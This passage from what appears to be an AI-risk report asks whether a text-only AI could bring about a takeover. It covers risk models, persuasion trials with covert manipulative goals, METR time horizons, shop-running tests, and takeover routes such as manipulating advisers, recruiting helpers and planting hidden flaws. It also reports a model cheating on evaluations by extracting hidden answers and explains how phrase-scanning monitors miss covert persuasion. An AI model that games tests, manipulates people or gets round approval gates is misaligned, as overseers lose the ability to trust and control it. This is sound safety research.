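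Neither kind of model can include a route that nobody has thought of, so participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested that many current risk models may be lower bounds on the risk. Modellers of cyberattacks can at least work from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control.

### Separate thresholds for knowledge and control

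A single scale for capability hides the difference between knowing how to take over and being in a position to do it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates the two. He scores an AI from 0 to 1 on intelligence (I), which is how efficiently it picks out hypotheses that turn out to be right, on knowledge (K), and on control (C), which is the range of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and access. He then writes its impact on the world as

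IKC + KC + C.

The first term stands for new discoveries, the next for known procedures, and the last for the harm that anyone with enough authority can do without much understanding. Luuk uses the sum to keep these pathways distinct and doesn't present it as a calibrated law. Control appears in every term, so an AI with no control has no impact, however clever it is. An output-only AI could still do harm because it can communicate, and Luuk accepts that an AI might gain control by manipulating people.

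He sets one threshold, K\*, for the knowledge a catastrophe requires and another, C\*, for the control it requires. In his account of a fast catastrophe, a superintelligent AI starts with K\* or reaches it quickly, soon turns that knowledge into C\*, and then misuses that control. According to an appendix, how quickly the AI can turn knowledge into control depends on whether "deliberate, independently confirmed gates" lie between knowing what to do and being able to do it. His examples include approval through a separate channel, hardware that verifies who is giving an order, and rules that split a sensitive task between several people.

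An output-only AI would face such gates at the steps that depend on humans, and whether the gates are independent is crucial. Suppose three officials must each approve a request, and the AI has a 20 per cent chance of convincing any one of them. If they judge separately, its chance of getting all three approvals is 0.8 per cent. If they all ask the same AI whether to approve, its chance could be close to 20 per cent, and the second and third signatures add almost no protection. The adviser route in the previous section depends on this kind of false confirmation.

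Luuk also simulated an agent that makes progress by testing hypotheses, with and without gates where it must wait for permission. In a digital setting without gates, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. With ten gates it was only 2.8 times as fast, because both agents had to wait and the superintelligent one had little other delay to cut. However, the simulated agent always gets permission eventually and never has to persuade anyone. The result therefore measures speed, whereas the threshold for an output-only AI depends on its chance of getting through the gates. Luuk's conditions also cover only catastrophes that unfold within minutes to a couple of weeks, so they exclude an adviser that gathers power over years.

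### Do long chains make takeover look too unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people who split an event into many stages tend to give it far too low a probability, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post by jefftk (2016), quotes his reasons. People multiply probabilities without conditioning on the earlier stages, or they condition but don't revise their view of the world enough. They forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage. They also favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look improbable. Six stages at 50 per cent each give 1.6 per cent, and twelve give 0.02 per cent.

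The complaint about conditioning is the most serious one for takeover, because nobody knows how hard the steps are, and an AI that found the first few easy would probably find the rest easy too. For example, an analyst might consider two worlds equally likely. In one, people and institutions are vulnerable and each of six steps has a 90 per cent chance of success. In the other, they are robust and each step has a 10 per cent chance. Averaged over the two worlds, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6 per cent. But the actual chance that all six steps succeed is about 27 per cent, nearly all of it from the vulnerable world. Conditioning each step on the earlier successes gives the same result. After one success the vulnerable world is much more likely than the robust one, so the chance of the next step rises from 50 to 82 per cent, and by the sixth step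 it is 90 per cent.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if a risk model multiplies all its factors together, any factor of zero makes the whole risk zero. If direct access to tools were one of those factors, the estimated risk from an output-only AI would be zero, even though people can still act on what it produces.

Yudkowsky's example of the fallacy was jefftk's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work, meaning that people preserved at low temperature after death would later be revived. In reply, jefftk said that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages going well, and had left out alternative routes because he thought them extremely unlikely. He conceded that such estimates deserve less trust because it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. But he defended the method by pointing out that businesses routinely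 estimate what share of potential customers will get through each stage towards a purchase, which he thought works much better than guessing the final figure. The comparison helps less with takeover, which has no equivalent of the past sales that a business can check its estimates against.

*Conjunctive* models, in which several conditions must all hold, are the most exposed to Yudkowsky's objection. The forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of existential risk from power-seeking AI as an example. Disjunctive models, in which any one of several routes is enough, are open to the opposite objection, that an analyst can make a takeover look likely by adding routes. Twenty independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the true figure for each route is 1 per cent, that chance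 is only 18 per cent. Few people can tell a 5 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance when the event has never happened. Someone who says only that things could go wrong in many ways is also making a takeover look likely by adding routes, but gives no numbers to check.

Disjunctive models are right to include several routes to takeover, because the routes are real and leaving them out is an error too. But the routes may share a cause of failure. In the two imaginary worlds, 100 attempts would almost certainly include a success if people were vulnerable and would almost certainly all fail if people were robust, so the chance of takeover is about 50 per cent. An analyst who took the average chance of 27 per cent per attempt and treated the attempts as independent would conclude that takeover was virtually certain. Assuming independence makes this estimate too high, whereas it made the earlier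 estimate for a series of steps too low.

Unless we assume something about how the steps or routes are related, their combined probability can fall anywhere in a wide range. If six steps, judged separately, each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that all six succeed could be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent. If twenty routes each have a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent. Modelling the connections would narrow these ranges, but the work grows quickly with the number of quantities. Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities have ten pairwise correlations and ten quantities have 45. They report that most current models assume independence, although this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

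Analysts can partly account for the connection between steps by estimating each step for an AI with a stated score on a capability test, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different structures and comparing their results. Where the results differ, the analyst at least learns which assumption the answer depends on.

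## How well can AI change minds through text?

In the previous section's worked example, the threshold for an output-only AI depended heavily on how hard it is to get people to agree to something and act on it. Persuasion trials are the most direct evidence about this. Researchers have people talk with an AI and measure how much their opinions, answers or spending change. The AI can only use text, much like an output-only AI.

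### How a persuasion trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a policy. Each participant rates their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to chat with an AI that either argues for the policy or, in the control group, discusses something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the policy again. If the first group ends with an average of 62 and the control group with 50, the persuasive effect is 12 percentage points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. The control group shows how much opinions would have moved anyway, for instance because people answered the same question twice.

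An average effect of 12 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that about one person in eight moved the full 100 and nobody else moved at all. The difference matters for takeover because some routes require thoroughly convincing only a few people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines *persuasion* as any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Manipulation* is persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. An AI that shows a politician a genuine record of her adviser's absences is persuading her. If it exaggerates the danger of keeping him so that she panics, it is manipulating her, and if it invents a meeting between him and her opponent, it is deceiving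 her. An AI attempting a takeover could use all three, so trials of honest argument are relevant too.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people with proven skill and strong incentives. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI was one of six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and was instructed to persuade by providing information.

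The human persuaders came from five classes. All except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each class's effect compared with the control group and the AI's lead over that class, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
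| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached elite debaters | The same debaters after about eight more hours of training against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching was thorough. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by 1.0 point, which is small enough to be chance. (The 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters comes from pooling the AI's results across experiments. Compared only with the AI in the debaters' own experiment, the lead was 6.0 points, and this is the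 figure that fell to 4.1 after coaching.)

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive individual people were in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially disagreed with a proposal, 48 per cent of those the AI tried to persuade ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various classes of human persuader. The AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Officials who oversee an AI or take its advice would usually know far more about their own field than a survey participant does.

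### What slowing the AI down achieved

The AI wrote long replies at a speed no human could match. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore held the AI to human length and speed, with messages that averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds.

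Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is the best experimental evidence so far that narrowing an output channel weakens an AI's influence, though much of the influence remained. The limits cut the AI's words per conversation by about four-fifths, from roughly 1,900 to 350, but its persuasive effect fell by only about 30 per cent, from just under 14 points to just under 10. It was still as persuasive as the best humans in the trial, champion debaters who had trained against it. A developer that imposed the same limits on a chatbot would make it much less useful and still leave it that persuasive.

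The limits also apply to each conversation separately. Unlike a human debater, an AI can talk to many people at once, because a company can run as many copies of a model as it has customers. Ten thousand slow conversations at once would give the AI far more total influence than one fast conversation. To restrict that total influence, a developer would have to limit how many people the AI talks to, or prevent the copies from pursuing a common aim. The experiment also changed message length and speed together, so it can't show whether short messages, slow ones or the combination made the difference. It provides little evidence about much tighter restrictions, such as allowing only "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

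Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the number of checkable factual claims it could fit into a conversation. The limits on the AI cut that number from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. But the coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims. The reported increase implies that coaching raised their count from about three per conversation to about four and a half. Either they had some other strength, or each extra claim adds less than the one before.

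The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of that partner's claims were false. This is a problem for any defence that depends on users noticing errors.

### Small donations and fading opinions

A change of opinion may not lead to action, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

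The AI's threefold advantage over professionals shows that its lead extends to a real decision, but giving up 21 pence of unexpected money is a very small sacrifice. The result doesn't show how persuasive the AI would be when people stand to lose their savings, their job or their liberty.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

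An AI that had to keep a population on its side could not rely on one persuasive conversation with each person, because the effect would fade. Fading matters less if the AI needs someone to agree only once. For example, a politician whom it persuades to dismiss her adviser may regret it within days, but he will already have left. An AI that people consult every day could also renew its influence before it faded. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, increase it or wear it out, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the subjects for future research.

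### What makes a model more persuasive

If persuasion rose in step with general ability, researchers could estimate when AI will reach a given level of it by following the size of models. An earlier and larger project suggests that the connection is loose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. They compared several things that might make a model persuasive:

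- **Scale.** A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training went with an increase of about 1.6 points in persuasive effect. Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, there was no reliable relationship.
- **Further training.** The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade most, and sent only the winner. This added 2.3 points to open models that started at 7.3, but only 0.6 points to commercial ones.
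- **Instructions.** Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it to be as persuasive as it could, by 2.3 points. It also beat instructions to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from using a hundred times as much computing power in a leading model's initial training. A company could therefore make a model much more persuasive without making it noticeably better at anything else. This is a problem for estimates that reduce the takeover threshold to one number by assuming that all of an AI's skills rise together.

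The small effect of personalisation seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that an AI could find each person's weak point, because the personal information consisted of a participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some conditions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that has read someone's messages for a year would know far more. The researchers also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. A month after one experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, a slower decline than the results after five to ten months might suggest.

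### Does manipulation work better than argument?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when an AI has a hidden aim. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two fictitious food supplements. They then either talked to the model or read a set of cards.

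The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as moving people towards the riskier fund. In one version, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they specified no techniques and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The comparison group was given cards that were also biased in favour of one option, so the study measures how much the conversation added to one-sided reading material. The effects would probably look larger against a neutral comparison.

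The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means that talking to the model doubled the odds. Of the people whose finance cards argued against their initial choice, 35 per cent switched to the other fund. When the model argued against their choice, 62 per cent switched if it had only the goal and 65 per cent if it also had manipulative instructions. The odds ratios were 3.05 and 3.44.

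In the table, the figure before each slash is for the model with manipulative instructions, and the figure after it is for the model given only a goal. An asterisk means the 95 per cent confidence interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Held the same view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
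| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Committed some of their bonus | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

Opinions changed more readily than behaviour, and results depended heavily on the subject. In health, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model stiff and repetitive on medical subjects. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures. A persuasion score from one subject and one country is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model would persuade someone like a general or a central banker.

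The most useful finding for people who monitor AI is that the model instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues more often than the version given only a goal, but the two did not differ significantly on any outcome in public policy. Another AI searched the policy conversations for eight such cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies and 8.8 per cent of the second's. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while attacks on an outside group and attempts to make people doubt their sources of information correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory, and the AI that searched for cues was right on only 57 per cent of a set of difficult cases.

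Even so, how often a model uses manipulative phrases is a poor measure of how well it persuades. A monitor that scanned for such phrases would flag the openly manipulative version more than three times as often as the other version, which it would mostly miss even though the two were about equally effective. An adviser with a hidden aim might need only ordinary one-sided argument.

### What happens when people catch the AI out

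In most of these trials, participants could not tell whether the AI was right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) instead used quiz questions with correct answers. Participants earned money for answering correctly, while a partner, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. For each question, the researchers randomly chose whether the partner should argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

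Quiz participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. Claude's advantage was greatest when it argued for wrong answers, which participants accepted 45.7 per cent of the time from Claude and 35.4 per cent from humans. Participants got 55 per cent of questions right when Claude was misleading them, compared with 70 per cent for people who took the quiz alone.

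Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further quiz question, which would leave a lead of about four points by the tenth. DeepSeek v3, tested in a follow-up, became less persuasive at a similar rate, while the human persuaders did not.

The decline came mainly from questions on which the AI argued for a wrong answer. When it argued for right answers, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became more sceptical afterwards, and their overall compliance dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. People seem to lose trust in an AI faster than in a person, at least when they can see that the persuader is wrong.

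This is good evidence that people adapt, but no sensible schemer would choose Claude's position. Claude had to mislead people about half the time, on general-knowledge questions that many of them could already answer. If an adviser lied in only 1 answer out of 100, and only where its user had no independent knowledge, the user would have very little to learn from.

### Persuading without reading minds

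This report earlier listed theory of mind among the skills that people could not supply for an output-only AI. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how far persuasion depends on this skill. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. To choose the right facts, the persuader had to know what the target already knew and valued.

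The target in the first experiment was a program that responded only to relevant information, not rhetoric. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it could see the program's knowledge and values. When it had to discover them by asking, it did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. But when the targets were people, o3 did better than the human persuaders, and significantly better when it could see what the target knew and valued.

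So a model can persuade people without planning that requires a detailed picture of their minds, and a weakness in theory of mind is little reassurance about short conversations. That weakness might matter more in the adviser route, where an AI has to predict which omissions a politician would notice and what her staff will tell her. The program also roughly models a good decision procedure, which tries to ignore charm and respond only to relevant facts. o3 could not find the information it needed to do well against the program, although newer models might.

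### How high have the trials climbed?

An informal scale from 2026 helps to compare these results with what a takeover would need. It has five rungs:

1. *Subhuman* persuasion is weaker than that of a friend or a fairly good salesman.
2. *Ordinary human* persuasion is about as strong as that of someone close to you who badly wants something, or of an excellent car salesman.
3. A *charismatic leader* can give people new goals, to the point where some devote their lives to a cause.
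4. *Hypnotic* persuasion is stronger than any human's. In one form, the AI is like a charismatic leader who can speak to millions of people individually. In the other, it gets people to do things they would never normally do, by means that nobody understands.
5. With *arbitrary behavioural control*, the right words or sounds could make a person do anything the body is capable of.

The trials place current AI on the second rung, but they covered only short text conversations between strangers. In those, AI outperformed the experts it was tested against. Much of a friend's or salesman's influence depends on things the trials left out. Someone may give their mother the flowers she asks for because refusing could hurt her, and an employer can offer money and status. An AI on a screen has neither advantage, though it can make itself extremely useful.

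Nothing in the trials comes close to the third rung of the scale. A 13-point shift on a policy question, most of which disappears within a year, is very different from a new purpose in life. The scale also combines how deeply an AI can influence one person with how many people it can reach. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might have only ordinary influence over each of them and still reach more people individually than any leader in history.

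The routes from earlier in the report make different demands. Since nobody has tested them, the placings in this table are judgements.

| Route | What people would have to do | Rung it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| More access | Relax a restriction that already looks expensive | Ordinary human, or higher if the operators expect an attempt |
| Knowing helpers | Work secretly for an AI at serious personal risk | Charismatic leader, but only for the most receptive few |
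| Hidden flaw | Accept code or a design without checking it closely | Subhuman, if the AI has enough technical skill |
| Trusted adviser | Follow one plausible recommendation after another, then give up the power to overrule the AI | Ordinary human at first; perhaps charismatic leader or higher for the last step |

An AI might take over by these routes without the incomprehensible kind of hypnosis or direct control of behaviour, so ruling those out would not show that output-only AI is safe. There are good reasons to doubt that either is possible through text, because a brain may be too chaotic to steer precisely and a conversation reveals little of what the brain is doing.

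### Would slightly superhuman persuasion be enough?

People who think persuasion through text would be enough point to the number of users an AI can reach. If only one in a million of 700 million weekly users would take a serious risk on an AI's behalf, that would be 700 people. The AI would not have to be a mastermind if it were likeable and could bring together talented people who would never otherwise have trusted each other, as many human leaders do. Five capable people with different skills who all trusted the AI completely could accomplish a great deal.

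They also say that trust can take the place of eloquence in the adviser route, and that an AI could wait for an opportunity. Lenin spent years failing until a war gave him one. An AI could support several ambitious people at once and concentrate on whoever was making progress. People have seized whole countries with human powers of persuasion, so doing that can't require superhuman persuasion. The leaders of AI companies might be especially tempting targets because they control the systems and are already inclined to think well of them.

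Sceptics reply that history's persuaders depended heavily on their circumstances. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their son, and he lost it when other people murdered him. Lenin succeeded, but a great many would-be revolutionaries failed. Successful leaders also had parties, armies and widespread propaganda, which a boxed AI would have to get other people to provide. Even a dictator who controls a country is far from having lasting control over humanity.

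The sceptics' other main argument is that people resist persuasion. People who hear about a new trick become suspicious on their own, whereas flawed software stays vulnerable until someone repairs it. They ask friends, check other sources, and take more care as the stakes rise. It is also much harder to sell a car to someone who doesn't want one than to someone who does. Rivals with their own AI systems would try to persuade the same people of the opposite.

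Some sceptics also argue that evolution may have already brought humans near the limit of what persuasion can do, though plainly not of what mathematics can do, because people have competed to persuade each other for as long as they have lived in groups. The debating results weaken this argument, because AI has already beaten the human experts in text. They don't refute it, because the AI seems to have won by supplying more information than a human can type rather than through deeper insight into people.

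The trials support the believers on small, plausible requests, and the quiz experiment gives the sceptics some support on adaptation. The trials can't show how well people would protect themselves, because the researchers removed some of the usual protections. Liu and colleagues banned web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants leaving the browser window during the policy task so that they couldn't look up charities that did not exist.

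Much then depends on whether an AI could divide a takeover into requests that each look small. The adviser route works this way until its last step, where people permanently give up the power to overrule the AI. That step looks hard to divide or disguise. If people can give up that power gradually, through contracts, habits and the loss of those who know how to do the work themselves, an AI not much more persuasive than today's might be enough. But if a group of people must at some point knowingly make an irreversible choice, the AI would have to be much more persuasive, and the human steps in the worked example would be harder than the technical ones.

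### What the trials leave out

No trial described here kept people in contact with a persuasive AI for months. The longest contact any participant had was a few sessions or a ten-question quiz, and the follow-up surveys measured how much of a conversation's effect remained long after it ended. An AI adviser used for months would have time to build a record of good advice, learn its user's habits and try again after a refusal, but the user would also have more time to notice a pattern in its behavior.

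None of the trials tested people who were determined to resist. Participants had volunteered for a paid conversation and had no reason to guard against takeover. People confining a dangerous AI would presumably know that it might try to influence them, and role-play exercises such as the AI-box game are closer to that situation. The trials also tested persuasion on one person at a time, whereas committees, courts and armies require several people to agree and keep records that others can check. This could make persuasion much harder, unless all the members consult the same AI.

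These experiments also don't show whether AI can persuade people to make large sacrifices or do things they can't undo, and a larger budget would not change that. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so they used small bonuses, invented charities and fictitious supplements. Researchers could still learn more without harming anyone by warning people that their conversation partner has a hidden aim, paying them for resisting persuasion, letting them consult each other and a rival AI, and continuing the conversations for several months.

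## How are planning and resource acquisition tested when people must act?

After an AI persuades someone to act for it, its plan still has to be good and the person has to carry it out correctly. Researchers mostly test planning and execution separately. They measure planning in agents, which execute their own plans, and they measure how well people do with AI advice on tasks the researchers have chosen. Tests in which a model runs a small business fall between these two kinds of test.

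### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure of an AI's ability to complete long tasks is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The figure describes how hard the work is for people rather than how long the AI takes, which is usually much less.

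METR computes it in three steps:

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. A scaffold, which is software around the model, gives it tools and returns the results of using them.
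3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length divides the odds of success by the same factor. If b is 0.7, a value chosen here for illustration, that factor is about two. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A plan whose steps must almost never fail depends on this unmeasured part of the curve.

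### What the figures show about long tasks

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. A test can't locate the point where a model starts to fail if few of the tasks are hard enough.

In June, METR (2026) obtained three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

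| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years. METR regards none of the three values as robust, and other evidence led it to think that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It isn't obvious which row is right for estimating the takeover threshold. A model that finds a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding weaknesses in a system is a skill that could help it get past defences.

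The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would pass a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

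Models do worse when the work calls for judgement. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a takeover would probably be more like these tasks than like fixing software, since no program can check a strategy for dealing with governments.

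Results from real workplaces are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working alone completed 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50 per cent horizon of under four hours, at most a tenth of the working week reported for METR's tasks, though the two figures may not describe the same models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

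In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, so forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. METR accepts part of this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. But the workplace figures are rising quickly too. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23 per cent in March.

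### What changes when the AI can only advise

An agent in METR's tests can run a command, read the error message and try something else, as often as its budget allows. METR cites debugging a complex system as a typical task of several hours, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. An output-only AI would have to write a fix, wait for someone to run it, and rely on that person to send back the relevant part of the result. If the work took 300 attempts and the person spent two minutes relaying each one, that alone would take ten hours. Most people would give up long before then, so the AI would have to make much more progress with each answer than an agent does with each attempt.

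Working through a person also has advantages. Someone who has spent years in a ministry or a company knows a great deal that nobody has written down, and can supply some of the judgement that models still lack. METR's tasks don't draw on that kind of knowledge, because they are self-contained so that a newcomer can do them. A model and an experienced official might together manage a project that the model would fail at alone. A time horizon measured when a model has tools is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an output-only AI could achieve through people.

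The test environment is also passive. A computer runs whatever command the agent gives it, but a person can refuse, forget, or do something slightly different and not mention it.

### Letting a model run a shop

An AI can obtain money by persuading people to donate, as in the trials described earlier. To run a business, it must also manage money and keep track of its commitments for months.

Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, built a simulation called *Vending-Bench* in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices, while software plays the suppliers and customers. The best model finished with over $2,000 on average, more than the one person who tried the task. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, often after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Later models have done better.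 By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in a revised version of the simulation.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend (2025). The model lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and told people to pay into an account that did not exist. In a second phase, which Anthropic reported that December, newer models mostly stopped losing money. They also had better tools and had to follow stricter procedures before quoting a price, so the improvement didn't come from the models alone.

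Project Vend resembles the situation of an output-only AI in that people did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves, and Anthropic provided the premises, the starting money and many curious customers. The model decided what to sell, what to charge and who got a discount. However, it could change prices and send messages without anyone's approval, which an output-only AI could not do. The owners could have closed the shop at any time. The experiment measured how well a model earns money, not how much it influences the way the owners spend it.

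*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models take more power than they need. It put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and looked for unnecessary steps such as adding a personal key to the administrator's account. It ignored whether a model completed its task, so it measures the propensity to gain power, not the capacity, and its results don't help to locate the takeover threshold. After correction for the automated judge's mistakes, the models' rates of taking such steps ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent. Grok 4 Fast, which scored zero, tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left it fewer opportunities to take them.

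### Uplift trials

Uplift is how much using an AI improves a person's chance of completing a task. Trials that measure uplift are the closest existing test of someone carrying out an AI's advice, because the AI supplies only answers and the person does everything else.

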